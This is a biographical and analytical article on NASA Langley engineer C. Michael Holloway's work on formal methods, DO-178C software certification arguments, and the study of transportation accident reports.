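# C. Michael Holloway: a career in assuring safety-critical aviation software

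## Career at NASA Langley and the problem it addresses

C. Michael Holloway is a research engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. He studies what would justify believing that a piece of software is safe enough to fly, a question that every aviation regulator faces. He joined Langley in 1983 and has published on the question since the early 1990s. His early papers mostly promote mathematical proof, while the later ones examine the often unwritten arguments behind software standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has sponsored much of the later work. He is not Paul F. Holloway, the aerodynamicist who, as NASA's *Paul F. Holloway* recounts, became Langley's sixth director.

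### Approving software before it has a service record

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could cause death, injury or the loss of an aircraft. Before an airliner enters service, the FAA must certify it, which means formally approving the aircraft and its equipment, including the software. The FAA would like to know how often the software fails in service, but it must decide before the aircraft has any service record.

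Running the software for a long time on the ground does not solve this problem. In *NASA Langley’s Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods*, an overview that Holloway co-wrote, Butler, Carreño and colleagues (2002) calculated how much testing it would take to measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, on a one-hour mission. A tester would have to run the system for more than 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

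They were equally critical of a popular alternative, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the onboard computers take a vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail together is tiny, even when each fails about once in 10,000 hours. But several experiments on low-reliability software had rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level. Checking the assumption for highly reliable software would take as much testing as the original problem did. They concluded that voting between versions can create an "illusion" of extreme reliability.

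So the regulator has to judge the software indirectly, from how the developers wrote it and what they can show about their checks on it. For airliners, a single document largely determines what evidence counts.

### DO-178C and its missing reasons

That document is DO-178C, the guidance that most developers of airliner software follow to get approval. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish it jointly. The first edition dates from 1982, and the 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite. A joint committee worked from March 2005 to November 2011 on the modest update that became DO-178C. Regulators recognised it in 2013.

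DO-178C grades software by level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The level sets how many objectives the developer must meet, with 71 at Level A, 69 at Level B and none at Level E. Some objectives concern the program itself, such as whether the executable code complies with the high-level requirements, and others concern the process, such as whether the developer has a working system for reporting problems and controlling changes. At Level D, the tests need only cover the high-level requirements, while stricter levels also require evidence that the tests exercised the program's structure, for instance by executing every statement.

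The guidance mostly doesn't explain the reasons for its requirements. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a set of slides from an avionics manufacturer, notes that a higher level brings more objectives with "no explicit rationale for leveling". In *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), Holloway made a similar complaint about the guidance as a whole, arguing that it is hard to predict whether a standard will keep succeeding if nobody knows why it has succeeded so far.

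Holloway did think it had succeeded. His evidence in 2013 was that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, and that software-heavy equipment had made flying safer. Ground-proximity warning systems, for instance, had nearly eliminated accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into terrain. The first claim is harder to make now, because in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. One can reply that the software met its requirements and that the requirements were wrong, but the aircraft were still unsafe.

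Even a clean safety record would not show that software standards were the cause, since airliners also have cautious designers, simple backups and trained crews. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway conceded that aviation software has a good safety record but maintained that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what working would mean. This is a striking statement for two researchers at a government aeronautics laboratory to put in an abstract, and it helps explain much of Holloway's career.

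### Formal methods and assurance cases

Two techniques recur throughout Holloway's career. The older is formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify software or hardware and prove properties of it. Each step of a proof must follow one of a few allowed rules, so a machine can check the proof.

NASA was developing an alerting system to let aircraft land in poor visibility on parallel runways 2,500 feet apart, when the minimum for independent landings was 4,300 feet. Testing can cover many pairs of approaches, but the Langley researchers set out to prove that the algorithm would give its warning a set number of seconds before a collision for every possible pair of positions and every possible trajectory. They assumed that one of the two aircraft was on its intended course when the algorithm made its prediction, and a proof covers only situations that meet its assumptions. Butler and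 colleagues admitted that a complete proof, from the requirements to the finished program, was rarely done in practice, and they recommended formal methods for the most critical parts of a system.

The other technique is the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a desired attribute. When the attribute is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Holloway's 2013 paper lists five components: claims, evidence, argument, context and assumptions. A developer might claim that a system is safe enough for its intended environment, and support that with narrower claims, such as that the design has eliminated a particular hazard. Test results and hazard logs are evidence, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Context defines the terms and specifies the conditions, such as the type of aeroplane, since different parts of the US regulations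 apply to large transport aeroplanes and small commuter aeroplanes. Assumptions are statements that the case relies on without showing them to be true. For example, an argument that the developer has dealt with every identified hazard assumes that somebody identified all the credible ones.

The traditional study of argument has its own terms for most of this, which are more useful for following Holloway's later work. The conclusion is what an argument claims, the premises are the statements offered to support it, and the warrant is the reason those premises are enough. Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with boxes for claims and arrows down to the evidence.

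A main argument can also come with a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the main one. For example, a program can be correct even if its tests skip a few lines, so the requirement that tests execute every statement is not part of the argument that the program is correct. Meeting the requirement does give people better grounds for believing that argument.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) contrasts the safety case and standards approaches to certification. Under the safety case approach, the applicant must state the claims, evidence and argument but is generally free to choose the methods. Under the standards approach, the applicant follows guidelines that generally specify which processes to use and which documents to produce. DO-178C takes the standards approach, and Holloway has spent over a decade looking for a safety case within it.

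### The formal methods team

Holloway earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Virginia in 1983 and started at Langley the same year. He also did graduate work at the University of Illinois in Champaign-Urbana, but the public record does not show whether he completed a degree there.

Langley was working on the subject before Holloway arrived in 1983. Goodloe, in *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems*, traces the centre's involvement to the late 1970s, when it had a contract with the research institute SRI International and the manufacturer Bendix for a fault-tolerant flight computer called SIFT. The computer, which reached Langley in 1981, used six processors and was meant to meet the same one-in-a-billion figure. A second contract called for a formal proof that SIFT's operating system was correct. Goodloe calls verifying the whole operating system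 "overly ambitious", but the project produced basic results on how computers can keep their clocks synchronised and reach agreement when some of them are faulty. It also started the line of software tools that led to PVS, the proof system the Langley group came to rely on.

Holloway first appears in NASA's list of the Langley group's publications in 1992, as co-editor of the proceedings of the second NASA formal methods workshop. He also edited or compiled the proceedings of the next three, in 1995, 1997 and 2000. In these years he worked most often with Ricky Butler, the first author of the group's overviews. The two published a report with Ben Di Vito in 1994 on the design and formal verification of a computing platform for real-time control, and a short article in *IEEE Computer* in 1996 on what was keeping industry from using formal methods. Holloway made his best-known case for formal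 methods in 1997.

The group was small, with five civil servants and contractors from three firms, according to an early overview, *NASA Langley Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods*. Di Vito was one of the contractors until NASA hired him in 1998, according to NASA's *Benedetto L. Di Vito*. By 2002 the overview had ten authors, including Butler, Di Vito and Holloway, as well as Kelly Hayhurst, who worked with Holloway on aviation software guidelines, and Paul Miner, who specialised in fault-tolerant hardware. The group was then part of Langley's Assessment Technology Branch.

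The team's stated aims in 2002 were to make formal methods usable on high-integrity systems built in the United States, to move the techniques into industry through demonstration projects, and to use them for NASA's own goals in aeronautics. To set up a demonstration, the team first looked for someone in a company who already believed in the idea. NASA would then pay its own team to apply formal methods to one of that company's problems, so that the company saw what the methods could do and the researchers learned how real components worked. If the benefit looked large enough, the company was supposed to start its own programme. Butler and colleagues acknowledged that the tools were not of production quality, and that working engineers often had difficulty doing what was feasible for the experts who had built them.

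They also saw that the certification rules were an obstacle, because a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a proof if the regulator gives no credit for it. Part of the plan was therefore to work with the FAA on changing how certification treats formal methods. The rules eventually changed, and a supplement published alongside DO-178C allows formal methods to replace some, though not all, testing. Goodloe credits Langley engineers, whom he does not name, with a critical role in getting the supplement approved. The public record does not show whether Holloway sat on the committee that wrote DO-178C or its supplements.

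### From proofs to standards and arguments

Holloway moved away from proof gradually, and certification was an early part of that change. In 1998 he co-wrote a report on an industry workshop about streamlining the approval of aviation software. His co-authors included Hayhurst and John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who later helped develop the idea of the confidence argument. From 2003 Holloway also published a series of papers with Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow on how investigators explain accidents. That year he chaired the second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents, whose 19-member programme committee included people from medicine and the behavioural sciences as well as aviation and computing.

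Much of this work appeared at the International System Safety Conference, where Holloway presented regularly from 1999. One of his papers there, from 2002, has the playful subtitle *Polly Ann Smith Co. v. Ned I. Ludd*. His 2013 biography lists him as a member of the society that sponsors the conference, and of the engineering association IEEE and its Computer Society. There is no public record of him holding office in the safety society or winning any awards.

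By 2008 Holloway was writing explicitly about arguments. His *Safety Case Notations* sketched five ways to write a safety case as text, for readers who do not think in diagrams. Heavner and Holloway (2017) later worked out two non-graphical notations in detail. The Friendly Argument Notation, which Holloway (2023) revised, is also a text-based way to write and evaluate arguments. Unlike some rival notations, it has a place for counter-arguments, which is unusual in a field where the person writing the safety case normally wants the system approved.

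The largest project began in September 2012, when the FAA and NASA jointly sponsored an effort to write down the assurance case that DO-178C leaves unstated. Holloway (2012) reported the first steps in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, presented at a conference in Edinburgh that October, and *Explicate ‘78* later presented the explicit case. In 2013 Holloway noted that the FAA had partly funded the work but had no part in approving the paper, and later publications include a disclaimer that nothing in them represents the official views of either agency.

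In this later period, Holloway worked with Graydon, a colleague at Langley, on how to test whether safety standards are effective, and wrote with Kimberly Wasson about how to assess an argument. The most recent paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, written with Zamira Daw of the University of Stuttgart, addresses misconceptions about the Overarching Properties, three properties proposed as a sufficient basis for approving a system.

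Daw and Holloway's paper, on the programme of the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in Montreal in September 2025, places Holloway in Langley's Safety-Critical Avionics Systems Branch. The formal methods group belongs to the same branch. Goodloe describes the branch's mission as covering new ways to design, verify and assure software for systems on which lives or missions depend. Most of the colleagues from the 1990s have left. In April 2026 the group's NASA staff page listed Butler, Di Vito and Hayhurst as previous members. Holloway was not among them, which is weak evidence that he had stayed, and the public record does not show whether he was still at NASA in late 2026.

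## The argument for formal methods and the study of accidents

By 1997 the formal methods team at Langley had spent years promoting mathematical proof to industry, but most working engineers still did not use it. Advocates usually blamed poor tools, high costs, overselling or the engineers' weak mathematics, and Holloway had co-written an article along those lines the year before. In *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods*, Holloway (1997) considered the possibility that the advocates' argument was bad. He reasoned that people are justified in rejecting an assertion if the arguments for it are insufficient, even if the assertion is true.

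### The usual argument

Holloway put together a typical version of the argument from the Langley team's papers, including his own, and from reports Langley had sponsored. It starts with the poor state of software, using figures from a 1994 article in *Scientific American*. For every six large systems that went into operation, companies cancelled two others, and the average project overran its schedule by half.

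Software differs from physical systems in two ways. First, it is discontinuous. Physical systems mostly respond smoothly, so if a beam holds under one load and under a heavier one, an engineer can infer that it holds under the loads in between. In software, a small change in input can change a decision and send the program down a different path, so tests at two inputs reveal little about the inputs between them. Second, software is complex, and complexity leads to design flaws. Programs don't wear out, so they can fail only through design flaws.

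The argument then covers three ways of dealing with the flaws: testing, design diversity (voting between separately written versions) and fault avoidance (not making the mistakes at all). Testing fails because it would take 10⁹ hours, or 114,000 years, to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a one-hour mission, and even a test that long would not give much confidence. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If λ is 10⁻⁹, the program has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of surviving a test of 10⁹ hours, even though it is no better than the limit. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take a test of about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years.

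Design diversity fails because separately written versions do not fail independently, as experiments have found. That leaves fault avoidance. Formal methods are the most rigorous, and therefore the most promising, form of it, so software engineers should use appropriate formal methods.

### Fifteen propositions

Holloway stripped this down to fifteen propositions, labelled P1 to P15. The conclusion, P15, rests directly on four of the others:

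- Software has design flaws (P6), because it is complex (P4) and complexity results in flaws (P5).
- Engineers must handle those flaws (P7).
- They must use fault avoidance to do it (P11), because there are only three approaches (P8), and the discontinuity of software (P3) makes both testing (P9) and design diversity (P10) inadequate.
- Formal methods are the most promising kind of fault avoidance (P14), because they are the most rigorous (P12) and more rigour means more promise (P13).

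The conclusion does not depend on the remaining two, that software is bad (P1) and that it differs from physical systems in at least two ways (P2). Holloway accepted P6 and P7 as obvious, at least for systems like avionics. He accepted P11 too, but thought the advocates had defended it badly. Even enthusiasts for testing want engineers to avoid faults, so the attack on testing was unnecessary, and it might make those enthusiasts stop listening.

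In the full argument, the case against design diversity is based on the experiments on independence, but in Holloway's shortened version it is based on the discontinuity of software, which is a weaker reason.

His main objection was to P14. All the claimed benefits of formal methods come from their rigour, and their advocates asserted that rigour is promising without showing it. Holloway called this begging the question, the fallacy of using the conclusion, usually reworded, as a premise. The charge is slightly too strong, because P13 is a general statement about rigour, and P14 follows from it and P12. But hardly anyone who doubts formal methods would grant P13, and the advocates offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison showing that more rigorous methods leave fewer flaws. Graydon, later Holloway's colleague at Langley, similarly questioned whether writing assurance cases in formal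 logic would improve them, and said it would shut out readers who don't know the notation.

### The replacement and its weak points

Instead of repairing the old argument, Holloway wrote a new one with five propositions:

- Q1: Software engineers strive to be true engineers.
- Q2: True engineers use appropriate mathematics.
- Q3: Therefore, software engineers should use appropriate mathematics.
- Q4: Formal methods are the mathematics of software.
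- Q5: Therefore, software engineers should use appropriate formal methods.

He supported Q1 with an early definition of software engineering and Q2 with a remark by the computer scientist David Parnas about what people expect of professional engineers. He wrote that Q4 is true by definition. He considered the result conclusive.

The new argument is certainly simpler, but it depends heavily on the word "appropriate". An engineer who thinks that no formal method suits the project can accept Q5 and change nothing. Holloway had a good reason for including the word, since inaccurate or incomplete mathematics has caused disasters in traditional engineering. He also conceded that many formal methods tools were closer to the Wright Flyer than to the Boeing 777. But the practical dispute was about which methods are worth their cost on which projects, and the new argument doesn't address it. The old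 argument, with its failure probabilities and test hours, was at least an attempt to do so.

The definition in Q4 causes another problem. If formal methods are simply the mathematics of software, then a programmer who works out how a program's running time grows with its input is already using them. The engineers Holloway wanted to persuade were resisting something narrower, mainly specification languages and proof tools. Q4 is true under the broad definition, but then Q5 gives nobody a reason to learn a proof tool. If the term is limited to what the engineers were resisting, Q5 is what the advocates want, but Q4 needs evidence. The argument does support the modest verb in the paper's title, because an engineer who accepts Q1 and Q2 has a reason to *consider* formal methods before dismissing them.

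Will Larson, an outside reader, recommended the paper in *Comments on "Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods"* but doubted that discontinuity is as serious a problem as Holloway claimed. His example was a short function in the programming language Erlang that checks its input and adds an item to the front of a list. The function has no side effects, so it changes nothing elsewhere in the program. Larson suggested that if developers built a whole system from such functions, they could test each one separately and still trust the combination. That would remove one source of surprises, but a function without side effects can still return one answer at 9,999 feet and a completely different one at 10,000, so tests at some altitudes may not reveal how it behaves at others.

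Larson also found it naive to say that engineers must handle design flaws, because in large companies managers decide which flaws to fix, on business grounds. This objection suggests why a better argument addressed to engineers might not change what their companies do, but it doesn't refute P7, which concerns what ought to happen in systems that can kill people.

### Accidents as failures of control

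From 2003 Holloway and Chris Johnson extended this interest in reasoning to the study of accidents, where investigators have to argue from evidence to causes. In *The ESA/NASA SOHO mission interruption*, Johnson and Holloway (2003) applied a new accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to the near-loss of a spacecraft. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the model. She and John Knight had run one of the experiments on design diversity that Holloway cited in 1997.

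Most accident models describe a chain of events. Leveson (2004) accepted that such models work well when a physical part breaks, but warned that the model investigators use influences which data they collect and which causes they identify. STAMP instead treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. An accident can follow if the controller gives an unsafe command or has a false picture of the process, even when every component works as designed. Managers are controllers too, since they direct engineers through schedules, staffing and procedures.

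The spacecraft was SOHO, a solar observatory run jointly by the European Space Agency and NASA. According to the ESA/NASA investigation board, ground controllers lost contact with it on 25 June 1998, during planned calibrations and manoeuvres. NASA's *The Million Mile Rescue* traces the trouble to code changes intended to make the gyroscopes last longer. One command sequence switched a gyroscope off but lacked the code to switch it back on. The team had a tight schedule and too few people, and did not test the changes thoroughly. When SOHO began to malfunction, the team bypassed standard procedures to get it working again quickly, and failed to notice that a gyroscope was inactive.

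This suits STAMP well, because the controllers were sending commands in the false belief that the gyroscope was running, and their managers, one level up, had set the schedule and the staffing. But a single case cannot show that STAMP finds causes that ordinary investigators miss, and the official board had already covered ground procedures and management structure in sections of its report. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, still promotes STAMP as a basis for replacing safety tools that are mostly 50 to 70 years old.

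Also in 2003, Johnson and Holloway published a survey of formal logics for analysing mishaps. In *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports*, Holloway and Johnson (2006) drew on the survey to criticise counterfactual definitions of a cause, the main formal type. Under these definitions, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. They considered this too narrow, because it tends to exclude organisational factors. Poor oversight may well contribute to a crash, for example, but nobody can prove that better oversight would have prevented it. They also considered it too broad, because it makes it hard to tell causes from conditions. By this test, the launch of SOHO caused its later trouble, but no investigator would list the launch as a cause.

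Logic can still be useful for checking a report. Loer's formal analysis of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago found that the official report's statement of probable cause omitted something that was in the body of the report. In 2006 Holloway and Johnson doubted that mathematics could settle what caused an accident, but they still thought that engineers, particularly in the United States, were making too little use of formal methods to check algorithms.

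### Whether investigators blame the operator

People at safety conferences often claimed that investigators blame most accidents on human error and stop looking once they have someone to blame. Holloway and Johnson had read many accident reports and suspected this was wrong. For *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* (2005), they collected the 114 major accident reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted from 1996 to 2004, which covered aviation, rail, highways, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials.

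They took the Board's statement of probable causes and contributing factors from each report. Each then separately split the statement into individual causes and put each cause in a category. Later they merged the categories into individuals, organisations, equipment and other. For a crash in which a coach driver fell asleep, one of the two analysts counted five causes: the driver's failure to rest, a second driver's failure to intervene, poor oversight by the coach company, poor oversight by its parent company, and the lack of passenger restraints.

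One analyst attributed 50% of all causes to organisations and 31% to individuals; the other attributed 49% and 32%. These percentages depend on how finely the analyst divides a sentence, and the coach company and its parent count twice for what is arguably one failure. Counting whole reports avoids this problem. One analyst found only 16 reports that cited individuals but no organisation, and 40 that cited organisations but no individual; the other found 15 and 33. For these reports, at least, the claim that investigators stop once they find someone to blame is false.

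Both analysts expected this result, which is a reason for caution. They tried to compensate by choosing human error when in doubt and by counting maintenance mistakes as individual failures. They also listed every report so that others could repeat the work. They left out the NTSB's shorter accident briefs, so the finding covers only the Board's fullest investigations.

The result is also weakest in aviation, Holloway's own field. Each analyst found that nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals but no organisation, more than half of all such reports in the study. Only seven or eight aviation reports cited organisations but no individual. Holloway and Johnson acknowledged that aviation was the one mode in which more reports cited individuals than organisations, but they treated the difference as marginal.

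In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, Johnson and Holloway (2007) used much the same method on 22 American and 160 Canadian reports on accidents at sea. The ranges below are the two analysts' figures for the share of all causes.

| Reports | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| US, all modes, 1996–2004 | 31–32% | 49–50% |
| US aviation, 1996–2004 | 42–43% | 44–47% |
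| US maritime, 1996–2006 | 24–29% | 53% |
| Canadian maritime, 1996–2004 | 50–51% | 12–15% |

The Canadian row comes from the paper's charts, which do not match its table of counts. In that table, human error makes up 41% of causes for one analyst and 43% for the other. The text also describes grouping maintenance and operations with organisations, which would raise the organisational share to 28% and 22%. Individuals still account for a much larger share than organisations, but the contrast with the American reports is smaller than in the charts.

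The contrast may arise because Canada's reports include near misses and many accidents to small boats run by their owners, where there is hardly an organisation to criticise. Investigators in the two countries also have different training and methods, so the percentages may partly reflect differences between the investigators rather than between the accidents.

That is a problem for the lesson Holloway and Johnson drew about automation. In 2005 they advised scepticism towards claims that replacing human operators would greatly reduce accidents, and in the maritime paper they thought their results undermined such arguments. But if a careless company sends out a coach with a tired driver and it crashes, the report cites both the company and the driver, and a machine that doesn't get tired might have prevented the crash. The 2005 study found an individual cause in 59% to 67% of reports. Automation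 may fail to reduce accidents greatly for other reasons, including mistakes by the organisations that build and run it, but counting cited causes cannot establish that.

### The missing step between findings and causes

Accident reports usually state their findings and evidence clearly, but don't explain why the evidence supports the findings. Johnson warned in *Improving Accident Reports* that they often contain fallacious arguments, and Holloway later co-wrote a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments. *Using CAE Diagrams to Visualise the Arguments in Accident Reports* describes an earlier method that links conclusions to analysis and evidence in a diagram. In *A Technique for Showing Causal Arguments in Accident Reports*, Johnson and Holloway (2005) tried a similar approach on a case where the investigators had disagreed.

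In October 2001 a school bus in Omaha, Nebraska, met another bus in a narrow, curving lane through roadworks. The school bus ran off the road, went over the side of a bridge and fell 49 feet into a creek, and three children and one adult died. The NTSB's majority decided that the probable cause was the state roads department's failure to correct a hazardous work zone. Vice Chairman Rosenker accepted all 22 of the report's findings but dissented on the cause, naming the driver's inability to stay in the lane as the primary cause.

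Johnson and Holloway drew a line from each relevant finding to each position, with a plus sign if it supported the position and a minus sign if it undermined it. Ten findings supported the majority and eight supported the dissent, with five supporting both. One of those five was that the road's geometry made the oncoming bus appear to intrude into the school bus's lane. The majority saw this as a fault in the road, while Rosenker thought it helped explain the driver's mistake.

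So the findings could not settle the matter, and each side needed a warrant, a reason why its premises were enough to support its conclusion. The majority could rely on the principle that highway engineers must allow for limitations that affect a representative share of drivers. Rosenker pointed out that many vehicles had driven through the work zone safely. The two sides disagreed about how many drivers a hazard must endanger before the road, rather than the driver, becomes the primary cause.

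Holloway had examined the case for formal methods in a similar way in 1997. The method in both papers was to list the stated reasons, identify which ones the conclusion depends on, and check whether they are enough to support it. The diagrams need just as much judgement, and Johnson and Holloway admitted that where an analyst places a finding is subjective. They thought the balance favoured the majority, but noted that a diagram drawn only from the majority's report was unlikely to show anything else. They were also dissatisfied with the notation.

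### Learning from accident reports

In their 2006 paper, Holloway and Johnson urged safety engineers to read whole accident reports. Designers had often understood how bad an event would be but underestimated its likelihood, as with the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* and the foam that struck *Columbia*. Holloway and Johnson suggested putting more effort into removing severe hazards and less into making them rarer. This may be good advice, but accident reports are weak evidence for it, because they cover only the cases in which the unlikely event happened. Holloway and Johnson presented the benefits of reading reports as hypotheses they had not tested.

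Holloway and Johnson had a better example in the 1989 crash of United Airlines flight 232 at Sioux City, Iowa. Campaigners for mandatory child restraints on aircraft often cited the crash, and many people believed that unrestrained children had been less likely to survive it. According to the official report, three of the four unrestrained children lived, compared with 62% of everyone else on board. Four children are far too few to show that restraints make no difference, and Holloway and Johnson did not oppose mandatory restraints, which the NTSB had recommended after the crash. They used the case to show how easily people draw wrong conclusions about an accident when they haven't read the full report.

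## Finding and judging the argument inside DO-178C

Like many accident reports, DO-178C leaves out much of its argument. It lists objectives but seldom explains how meeting them makes software safe. In September 2012, Holloway began Explicate '78, a project to write out the missing argument. He and Patrick Graydon finished the project in January 2018 with a 191-page report for the FAA.

### Rules for reconstructing the argument

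The MITRE Corporation had already tried to turn the previous edition, DO-178B, into an assurance case. The case's top conclusion was that the developer had taken the DO-178B considerations into account, supported by one claim for each chapter. The case restates the document but gives no reason to trust software that complies with it.

In *Explicate ‘78*, Holloway and Graydon followed three principles meant to stop them from writing the case they would have liked to find:

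- Faithfulness to the text: they used DO-178C's own words wherever they could.
- Minimum speculation: if neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of supporting information gave a reason, they did not guess one.
- Explication before evaluation: they wrote the whole argument before judging whether it was any good.

Surprisingly, hardly any of the activities that DO-178C describes, such as particular ways of reviewing and testing, appear in the argument. DO-178C lets developers propose alternatives, so the activities are only suggestions, and being faithful to the text meant leaving them out.

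Holloway at first expected every objective to become a claim, but soon decided this was too simple. In 2013 he sorted the 71 objectives for Level A, the strictest level. He placed 21 in the main argument that the software is correct and 14 in the context. The other 36, about half of the total, went into the confidence argument, which concerns whether to believe the main argument.

They drew the result in a close variant of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The conclusion is in a box at the top, and arrows lead down through the warrant to the premises, all of which are necessary to support the conclusion. Each premise can have its own diagram, and the lowest premises point to evidence. Boxes at the side hold context and assumptions, which also apply to everything underneath. The standard GSN terms for a conclusion and a warrant are "goal" and "strategy".

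### The Level D argument

At Level D, the least demanding level with any objectives, the top conclusion is that the software does its intended job with acceptable safety. Four context notes explain the terms. For instance, the airworthiness regulations define acceptable safety.

Two premises support the conclusion. The first is that the high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, meaning that they correctly state what the aircraft needs from the software. The second is that the executable object code, the program that runs, satisfies the high-level requirements. Both premises are necessary. If a system has to warn the crew when the aircraft is too close to the ground, but the high-level requirements specify the wrong height, the code can follow those requirements perfectly and still warn the crew too late.

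The warrant is that software which correctly implements its requirements is acceptably safe. This is false in general, since a program can do exactly what its requirements specify and still kill people. Holloway and Graydon accepted it here because DO-178C rests on a mostly unstated assumption that a separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. Developers often add their own requirements, and DO-178C requires them to send these back to the safety process for analysis.

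Each premise then has its own supporting argument. For the high-level requirements, the developer must show that they comply with the system requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to a system requirement. DO-178C does not define an "accurate" requirement, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that people agree on a definition somewhere else. For the object code there are five premises:

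- The code complies with the high-level requirements.
- It is robust with respect to them, so it copes with abnormal inputs.
- It is compatible with the computer on the aircraft.
- The partitions that keep parts of the software from interfering with each other are sound.
- Any data files that the program relies on are correct and complete.

The conclusion of the confidence argument is that the evidence justifies enough confidence in the software's correctness for Level D. The argument relies on planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certifying authority. Configuration management, for example, means keeping track of versions and changes. If nobody labels the versions, the test results may belong to a different program from the one on the aircraft. The installed program could still be correct, but the tests would give no reason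 to think so.

The higher levels build on this argument. The main argument at Level A is the same as at Level B, and every extra objective goes into the confidence argument. On this reading, a developer who moves from Level B to Level A has to provide better grounds for believing the same claims about the software.

### Six observations and the missing reasons

Holloway and Graydon made six observations about the finished argument:

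1. It depends on a separate safety process, which also assigns the software level. If that process assigns Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.
2. It depends on good system requirements. If the requirements are bad, following DO-178C may simply produce a correct implementation of them.
3. It depends on the integrity of the developer's records. These are supposed to be complete, for example, but no objective directly demands proof that the requirements are complete.
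4. Its warrants are hard to discern.
5. Whether the supporting arguments are adequate depends on the project. In the abstract, it is hard to tell why three objectives are enough for the high-level requirements at Level D when Level C needs six. This may justify the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.
6. An alternative way to approve software, based on explicit arguments, seems feasible. The FAA was already exploring one in the Overarching Properties.

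The fourth observation, and the most important for Holloway's purpose, is that most of the warrants merely assert that the listed premises are sufficient. For instance, the warrant in the argument about high-level requirements is that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D software.

Holloway and Graydon thought better warrants would have required guesswork, and that every reader would have found a guess to dispute. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each objective belonged to a particular level. Holloway and Graydon were almost certain that relaxing the rule against speculation would have derailed the project at its first outside review.

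Many objectives may therefore never have had a shared reason to uncover. A warrant that merely asserts sufficiency can't help anyone predict whether DO-178C will keep working, as Holloway aimed to do in 2013. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to drop an objective or apply the guidance to a new kind of software. The project did, however, show where the reasons are missing.

It is also hard to confirm that the reconstruction is faithful. The FAA's former chief adviser on software reviewed early versions, and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts. But the reconstructed argument mostly quotes DO-178C and asserts that the quoted objectives are sufficient, so readers have little to object to.

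### Fallacies in real safety cases

Holloway had already helped to study how safety arguments go wrong. In 2006, he and three co-authors, including Greenwell and Knight, examined three published safety cases, two of them preliminary, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of the four authors separately read each case and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list.

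The reviewers found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. They found 14 in two pages of diagrams about managing European airspace as a single system, and only two in a Swiss case for storing radioactive waste in clay. They had picked cases that non-specialists could follow, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common fallacies are in safety cases generally.

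One version of the argument in the airspace case contained a fallacy of composition. It based the claim that the whole airspace was safe on the safety of each region, and did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to the next region. In the vertical separation case, four premises supported the claim that the design of crew training was valid, but three of them established only that someone had specified parts of the training.

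Greenwell and colleagues drew on these cases and five general lists of fallacies to compile 33 fallacies, in eight groups, for engineers without training in logic. They left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain them. That assumption is generous, since companies whose products depend on approval have an incentive to use both.

Two reviewers can find very different fallacies in the same argument. In the vertical separation case, one found 15 and the other 18, but only four were the same. Much of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated mistake, but they also flagged entirely different passages as ambiguous. Such reviews need expensive experts, and Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) took up the idea of automating them in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*.

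### Evidence needs an argument

DO-178C requires developers to produce a great deal of evidence, including plans, test results and records of problems. In his slides *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. If nobody states why the Level A evidence is sufficient, it is hard to know which parts matter most, or which parts developers could drop without harm. He concluded that evidence is always necessary but never sufficient.

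In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (2023), McCardel, Holloway and colleagues developed this into a general view. Their example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock is evidence that a rock broke the window only if it wasn't there before the window broke. Someone else might treat the same rock as evidence of what scratched the floor. Calling something evidence is therefore shorthand for an argument in which the evidence is one premise and the others usually go unstated.

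They recommended unpacking the argument by first stating the evidence and the conclusion as full sentences. The writer then imagines a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion, and adds as premises any beliefs the opponent would dispute. Finally, the writer chooses a qualifier, such as "likely", that matches the strength of the support.

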